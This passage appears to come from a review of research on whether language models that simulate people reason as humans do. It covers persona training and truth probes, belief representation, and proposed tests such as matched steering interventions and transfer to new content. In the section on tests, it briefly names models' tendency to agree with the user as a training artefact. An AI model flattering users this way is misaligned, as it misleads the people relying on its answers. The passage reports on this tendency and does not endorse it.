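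The model took on the personas convincingly, but its representation of truth barely changed. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training the model on 300 in-character answers raised the score of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05. Prompting also had little effect. A more thorough method, which included training on in-character self-descriptions, raised the score by 0.12.

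When a prompt alone set the persona, the false statements that the persona would have accepted still kept higher scores than other false statements, relative to their starting scores. This held for all 15 personas. The model therefore seems to encode something about what Darwin, for example, would believe without representing it as true. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track a related property, such as how likely a statement is to appear in a text.

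Behaviour was a poor guide to these changes. When told that many experts disagreed, the model trained on 300 answers defended its persona's false beliefs 14 percent of the time, while the model trained with the more thorough method did so 62 percent of the time. Yet the more thorough method moved the truth score only 0.07 further.

Researchers who simulate people usually want to measure what the character believes, and a general truth probe may not do that. The character's belief is easiest to distinguish from the truth when the two conflict. For example, the prompt could state that the banker will return nothing but that the investor expects half back. A probe for the investor's belief should then indicate half, and changing the representation it detects should change how much the investor sends.

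### Reasons to give models more credit

A process can be real social reasoning without being human-like. For example, a program reasons about another player if it estimates that player's habits with Bayes' rule and then picks the best response, even though people rarely do either exactly. So a model that doesn't work like a person may still be doing more than imitating the surface of human behaviour.

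Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, are more sceptical, arguing that language models' outputs reflect statistical associations in text rather than inference from a coherent picture of the world. They cite the drop in performance on theory-of-mind tasks when the stories or the wording change. This is a better argument than the common one that a system trained to predict words can't have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reject that argument because a system's training goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, for example, and they still came to track the truth in some areas. Similarly, a model that predicts dialogue from a negotiation may do better if it infers what each side wants.

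General-purpose mechanisms, such as Qwen's attention heads for outdated information, are evidence against human-like reasoning only if people use specialised mechanisms, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether they do.

Partial similarities are also evidence, though often weak. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model's process is human-like. If a geometric match would occur in 90 percent of human-like models and 60 percent of others, finding one raises the chance to only 27 percent. A result that would occur in 90 percent of human-like models and 10 percent of others raises it to 69 percent. Several weak results can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are reasonably independent. Decoding, geometry and steering results may all come from the same associations in the training text, so together they count for less than independent results would.

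### Simulated people with explicit reasoning

In *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, a position paper published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that simulated people need structured, revisable and traceable reasoning, because plausible behaviour alone doesn't make a simulation credible. They criticise the usual approach as "demographics in, behavior out". They propose GenMinds, a way of building agents with structured beliefs, and RECAP, a set of tests for whether researchers can trace the causes of an answer, whether the reasoning fits the person's background and whether it responds consistently to interventions.

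For example, a simulated commuter might oppose a new bus lane because she thinks it will slow her drive to work. If she learns that her journey will take no longer, her opposition should weaken, but her opinion of the local library should stay the same.

Whether a simulation needs human-like reasoning depends on its purpose. A model that has accurately forecast many similar surveys may be good enough to forecast the next one, whatever happens inside it. Predicting how people will respond to a new policy is riskier, since past answers are a weaker guide.

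Explicit beliefs also have drawbacks. People hold contradictory opinions and often can't say why they made a choice, so an agent with a tidy set of reasons could be less human-like than one without. A model might also write down one set of beliefs and choose on another basis. Consistency under interventions is therefore probably the most useful of RECAP's criteria, because it tests whether changing a belief changes the answer.

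### Tests that could tell processes apart

Errors that a model shares with people are stronger evidence of human-like reasoning than shared correct answers. Taillandier and colleagues distinguish human biases that a simulation should reproduce, such as loss aversion, from artefacts of training, such as a tendency to agree with the user. Llama's preference for the letter A is also an artefact. Well-known biases are weaker evidence than obscure ones, because a model's training data may include descriptions of the experiments that revealed them.

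Sobotka and colleagues report a bias that Llama may share with people. In round 15 of the matrix games, a probe learned to decode the opponent's first and most recent moves from Llama's activations faster than the moves in between. People also tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best. But the speed at which a probe learns doesn't show how much each move affects the model's choice. A better test would change one past move at a time and measure the effect on the next choice, in both people and the model. If the first and most recent moves have the largest effects in both, and those effects are similar in size, the bias is more likely to have a similar source.

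**Matched interventions.** Researchers can make the same change for people and models and compare the responses, as with the banker's warning about a faulty payment system. To compare internal states, they could anger people with an insulting message, steer the model with an "angry" vector, and measure how often each rejects offers of $10 to $50 in the ultimatum game. Because the strengths of an insult and a vector have no common scale, the researchers could choose the steering strength that reproduces the human change at $20 and use it to predict the changes at the other offers. If anger makes people reject low offers but not equal ones, while steering makes the model reject all offers more often, the vector does not affect the model's choices the way anger affects people's.

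**Transfer to new content.** A direction or map should work on new material without being retrained, such as an invented currency, unfamiliar names or a game written after the model's training. Researchers should test people on the same material, because people don't always transfer what they learn. Someone who finds that a partner returns money they were trusted with might not expect that partner to share information. If a model predicted that the partner would share it, the model would have generalised further than the person, which would be evidence of a different process.
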